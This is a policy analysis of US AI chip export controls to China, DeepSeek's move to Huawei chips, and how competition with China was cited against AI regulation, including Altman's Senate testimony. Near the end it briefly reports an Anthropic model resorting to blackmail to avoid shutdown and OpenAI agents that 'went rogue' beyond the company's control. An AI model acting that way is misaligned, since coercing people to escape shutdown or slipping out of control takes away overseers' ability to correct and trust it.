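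In December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200, a much stronger chip, for selected Chinese customers. The easing followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Bauerle Danzman reports that Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

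Toner correctly predicted who would persuade whom. She was less accurate about the argument, since Lutnick favored selling American chips to China to keep it dependent on them, and trade bargaining also mattered. Trump did not revoke the controls, and Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, stayed off limits.

Toner's phrase "huge victory" is harder to judge, because the Chinese government did not want much of what Trump offered. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve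 large-scale imports. Chinese AI companies were much keener than their government, and several had obtained about 10,000 each. Toner was also talking about full repeal, which would have included better chips than the H200. Still, if Beijing had seen access to the H200 as a partial victory, one would expect it to have let more of them in.

### DeepSeek and Chinese chips

Beijing had chips from the Chinese company Huawei in mind as an alternative to Nvidia's. In April 2025, a week after the H20 restrictions, *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Huawei had trained a large model, Pangu Ultra, on its own Ascend chips. The model was decent but not as good as DeepSeek's. Kahn put the Ascend about 20% behind Nvidia's H100 in performance and at least 66% behind its Blackwell chips.

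DeepSeek moved the same way in August. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, wrote that DeepSeek had tuned V3.1 "to perform well on Chinese-made chips", and saw this as a sign of resilience against US export controls. The evidence was a post in which DeepSeek said a new format suited domestic chips that were "soon-to-be-released". DeepSeek was therefore preparing for chips that customers could not yet buy. The post did not show that it had trained V3.1 on Chinese chips, which would have been a bigger achievement, since training a model this large takes many chips working together for weeks. (The article also says, wrongly, that R1 was "distilled down" from V3.)

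DeepSeek took a much bigger step with V4, released in April 2026. It said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips in training, Gordon reported, and Huawei promised "full support" for running the model. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from the larger version, compared with $25 to $30 at Anthropic and OpenAI, and expected to cut the price once Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips. A week before the release, Huang had said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

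DeepSeek may still need Nvidia chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. The article does not describe the signs, so it is weak evidence about any one model. Its claim is compatible with DeepSeek's statement, because a company can use Ascend chips for part of the work and Nvidia chips for the rest.

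Gordon thought the export controls had sped up China's move to its own chips, which is very likely, since they took away the best alternative. They were not the only cause. Bauerle Danzman points out that Beijing had spent decades building a chip industry because it expected the US to use its position coercively. The events of 2025 and 2026 are more informative. The US relaxed the controls twice and Beijing discouraged or limited purchases both times, so selling chips clearly did not make Beijing dependent on them. Other things had also irritated Beijing. Lutnick had boasted on television that China was not getting even America's "third-best" chips, and Chinese officials worried about tracking devices.

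This fits Toner's view that the US could not take back the warning it had given China. It also weakens the common objection that controls only help Huawei, because by 2025 Beijing was itself protecting Huawei's market. Controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more from now on. Toner told Goldman that without access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Huawei had to rely on SMIC, which was about two generations behind.

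### Smuggling and rented chips

In January 2025, Brookings named smuggling and remote access as weaknesses of the controls, and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted the US to close both gaps. The US did not issue a rule on remote access until November 16, 2026. The rule requires data centers abroad that serve companies in China to identify their users, and exporters to get additional licenses to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

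Huang resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

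On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. On November 19 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

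Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company then announced that firms renting out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. He also wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

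Senator Elizabeth Warren was as critical of the government as of Nvidia. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that". The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

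## Competition with China as an argument about regulation

By 2025 American AI companies and politicians were also citing China in debates about domestic regulation. They argued that America's lead was small, that regulation would shrink it, and that losing it would be worse than the risks regulation might reduce. Goldman covered a prominent example on May 8, 2025, when Sam Altman testified before the Senate for the first time in two years.

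### The Senate hearing of May 8, 2025

The Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He offered senators a choice between "entrepreneurial freedom" and Europe's "command and control policies", and promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Cruz asked all four how close China was, according to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Altman said American models were the best in the world but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". To keep it, he wanted more infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

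Goldman (2025) wrote "Oh, what a difference two years make" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman had called government intervention "critical" at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Altman had also proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those with dangerous capabilities. The morning after her article appeared, Goldman said in her newsletter, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (Goldman, 2025), that senators hardly challenged his "change of heart". Lima-Strong (2025) also saw a notable shift in the industry's position in *Transcript*.

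The change was sharper than Goldman's article shows. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the EU's, and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." A licensing agency is a form of prior approval, but Goldman did not quote this exchange. Altman did not say he still favored licenses for the few most dangerous models, which would be a narrower system than the one Cruz described. He explained himself best when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, but that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned "more about how the world works."

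Goldman also noted an "absence" of references to AI safety in Altman's testimony, compared with dozens in 2023. She was right about the change in emphasis, but "absence" was too strong. Altman didn't mention safety in his spoken opening, in which he left his script to talk about growing up with a computer in St. Louis. But his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), has three sentences on it. They say that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in many fields, won't reach its full potential "unless it's safe", that it will create new risks, and that OpenAI tests its models by attacking them. In answer to questions, Altman also said he was proud of OpenAI's safety record, that outside testers were a critical part of its process, and that children needed much more protection than adults.

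### How OpenAI and others used the argument

Two months earlier, OpenAI had made the argument in its written proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Meyer (2025) covered for Fortune in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the government should neutralize any benefit China got from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". States had 741 AI bills pending at the time, so the companies had reason to worry about conflicting requirements. But OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state laws and offer a voluntary framework that would set no rules of its own. Companies that joined would get government contracts more easily.

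OpenAI also wanted a clear copyright exemption for training AI. It argued that China was "unlikely to respect" American or European copyright and probably had the same data already, so restrictions would hold back American labs and do little for authors. The argument about competition is plausible, but the one about authors is weaker, because they could still collect payment from American companies whatever Chinese companies did. Anthropic's later settlement over pirated books shows how large such payments can be.

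On May 7, the day before the hearing, OpenAI launched a program to help other countries build data centers on what it called "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). The company said the program would help counter China's influence. *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (Axios, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI also had a commercial reason to expand abroad, since it needed its enormous investments to pay off. Countries that joined would invest in Stargate, which *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever* (Goldman, 2025) had described as a $500 billion plan for data centers in the US.

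For her article on the program, Goldman interviewed Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Bogen saw "real value" in AI that served people in their own languages but was wary of the partnerships with governments, according to Tech Policy Press. Her caution was reasonable, because the first partner OpenAI announced, two weeks later, was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

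Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, was also worried about Chinese competition. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that DeepSeek showed why it was "crucial for America to continue to be at the forefront of AI development". He did not go on to argue against regulation. When Goldman asked about open models, he said his main concern was whether rogue states, terrorists or criminals could easily retrain them, and that nobody yet had the testing data to tell.

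Others used China to criticize Trump's policies. In *How Trump's tariffs could fuel China's AI push* (Goldman, 2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, said the tariffs could be a "massive gift" to China. He thought they might push allies toward Huawei's equipment and China's free AI models, which could bring surveillance and censorship. Thierer was Goldman's only source for the article, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar point at the May hearing, complaining that the tariffs were making enemies when the US needed alliances.

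By then people were using competition with China to support a remarkable variety of policies:

| Speaker | Policy | Reason involving China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state AI laws | The laws burden American companies but not Chinese ones |
| OpenAI | Exempt AI training from copyright | Chinese companies will use the data anyway |
| Adam Thierer | Change course on tariffs | Allies may turn to Chinese technology |
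| Senator Cantwell | Set technical standards through a federal agency | Moving slowly could produce "another Huawei" |
| Senator Ted Budd | Speed up permits for energy projects | China builds power supplies without such delays |
| Brad Smith | Remove caps on chip exports to many countries | Customers may look for other suppliers, which could help China |

Cruz and Cantwell both wanted to beat China, but that shared goal did not settle their disagreement about what standards do. Cantwell thought standards would help American companies move faster, while Cruz called "standards" a frequent "code word for regulations".

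### How small the lead is

Altman's estimate has held up well. One senator at the hearing estimated that China was two to six months behind on language models, and another put the US lead at about six months. Later estimates from DeepSeek and the UK's AI Security Institute were similar.

However, models are only part of the competition. Senator Eric Schmitt thought the American advantage in chips was more like a couple of years. Altman said widely used products gave American companies an advantage that good chips and models alone could not match, though he admitted he was "talking my book a little bit". Smith thought the most important factor was whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live outside both countries. The US could therefore be in a stronger position than a lead of only months in models suggests.

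### What regulation would cost

Altman gave the best evidence that regulation causes delay. He said OpenAI often launched new features and models later in the EU because of the long process required there. He also thought it would be very difficult to comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and Intrator worried that a state law could prevent a company from making full use of an expensive data center. If China is four months behind, a six-month approval process could let Chinese companies release comparable models first.

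But how much a rule reduces the US lead depends heavily on the kind of rule. The US government's voluntary framework of 2026 gives officials access to some new models for up to 30 days before release. If the lead is four to seven months, a 30-day wait uses up roughly a seventh to a quarter of it. Each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next, and the company can train its next model while it waits.

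A rule that slowed the research itself would set the US back more. If American progress slowed by 10% while Chinese progress continued at its current pace, a four-month US lead would shrink by a tenth of a month every month and disappear in 40 months.

That calculation assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that regulation would not give China the lead. They pointed out that Chinese developers relied heavily on American research, had trouble getting advanced chips and faced strict rules from their own government. If Chinese companies are fast followers, as Toner later called DeepSeek, slower American progress also gives them less to copy. Still, R1 weakened the case by showing that China was much closer behind the United States than it had seemed in 2023,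 and a country with a lead of a few months can more easily lose it through badly designed rules.

Smith's testimony also suggests that some regulation could help. He opposed prior approval, but he told Senator Todd Young that the US could not influence international standards if it did nothing. Because Congress had never passed a national privacy law, most American companies of any size were following European privacy rules at home. Smith also wrote that other countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it". If he is right that adoption decides the race, rules that make American AI more trustworthy could strengthen the American position. He offered no evidence that they would, and the rules he had in mind were light.

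### What losing would mean

Altman wrote in his statement that an American-led AI "built on democratic values" had to prevail over an authoritarian one. Dario Amodei had made a similar case in his January essay. It is reasonable to worry that a government which censors its citizens could gain influence over the technology other countries use. But the argument against regulation depends on a stronger claim, that this influence would be worse than the accidents or misuse that regulation might prevent.

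Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described a scenario at the AI+ Expo, a Washington event that his nonprofit runs, in which a competitor is about six months behind the US (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*). Normally that might be a fairly stable balance, but Schmidt fears that once AI reaches a certain level, progress will become so fast that the follower never catches up.

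When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same length produces a larger gap in capability. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, a country six months ahead has twice the capability of its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead means 64 times the capability. But the follower would still reach any given level six months later, so the lead becomes permanent only if it grows or if the leader uses those months to stop its rival.

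Schmidt's scenario is also an argument against racing. The side that expects to lose, he said, would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centers. The more decisive a victory in AI appears, the stronger the reason to attack before it happens. Schmidt had made a related warning in March with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The three argued that treating AI like the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, could backfire, according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. (Goldman traced Schmidt's proposed doctrine of "Mutual AI Malfunction" to a book he co-wrote in 2021, but it comes from the paper he published with Wang and Hendrycks.)

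In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race itself, which gives developers an incentive to neglect safety, from the dangers of merely talking about one. Such talk can discourage careful discussion even if nobody is racing, and it can help start a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak. Beijing's later reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips gives his argument some support, since a government in an all-out race would probably want every good chip it could get. But such a government might also be willing to fall behind for a while to build its own chip industry.

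Goldman saw something like the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described. After attending the Expo and a gala whose sponsors included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, she wrote that she had entered a "parallel AI universe" where winning the race against China was "front and center". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the gala that winning was not "open for discussion". In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, Goldman (2025) reported that she heard no discussion of copyright, or of an Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. She questioned whether the companies and the government were acting in the public interest "or simply in their own".

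Two such events don't represent Washington well, and one of them was meant to promote American competitiveness. But Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the whole year, finding that the White House's desire for AI companies to succeed had "largely drowned out" discussion of how to regulate the most advanced ones, while states took the lead on safety. Even so, senators at the May hearing had asked Altman about guardrails, independent testing and the protection of children.

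### AI money and Altman's later positions

The dispute over regulation soon reached elections. On November 18, 2025, Fortune published Goldman's report on AI politics in a New York congressional race, with "more fights to come" in the headline. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Fortune (2026) reported that two AI companies had spent $27 million on the race by the Democratic primary in June 2026, and treated the race as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, on whom neither company had spent heavily. Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of them.

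Amodei was at least as worried about China as his rival Altman, yet his company was on the pro-safety side. This suggests that concern about China does not naturally lead to opposing regulation.

Altman returned to Washington that June to oppose mandatory approval of new models. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money to test models and hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. This would help the government find dangers but give it no power to block a release. His position was close to the one he held in 2025, although the report, which relied on people familiar with his message, did not mention China.

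On July 29, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The brief report paraphrased him and did not say how such a law would work. His position could be compatible with his opposition to mandatory approval, because Congress could slow development in other ways, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2025 request for regulation that "does not slow us down".

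China had not fallen much further behind in the meantime, so if a US lead of a few months was a good reason not to slow down in May 2025, it was still one in July 2026. Altman more likely changed his position because the risks of going fast looked worse after OpenAI lost control of its own agents. He may also have hoped that China would slow down, or that the US could slow down without losing its lead.

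In September, Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*) that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI. He said it failed to do so because the technology moved fast and it was hard to regulate "the right things" without slowing innovation. His 2025 testimony can't have made Congress more eager to act, but by then Congress had already gone two years without acting.
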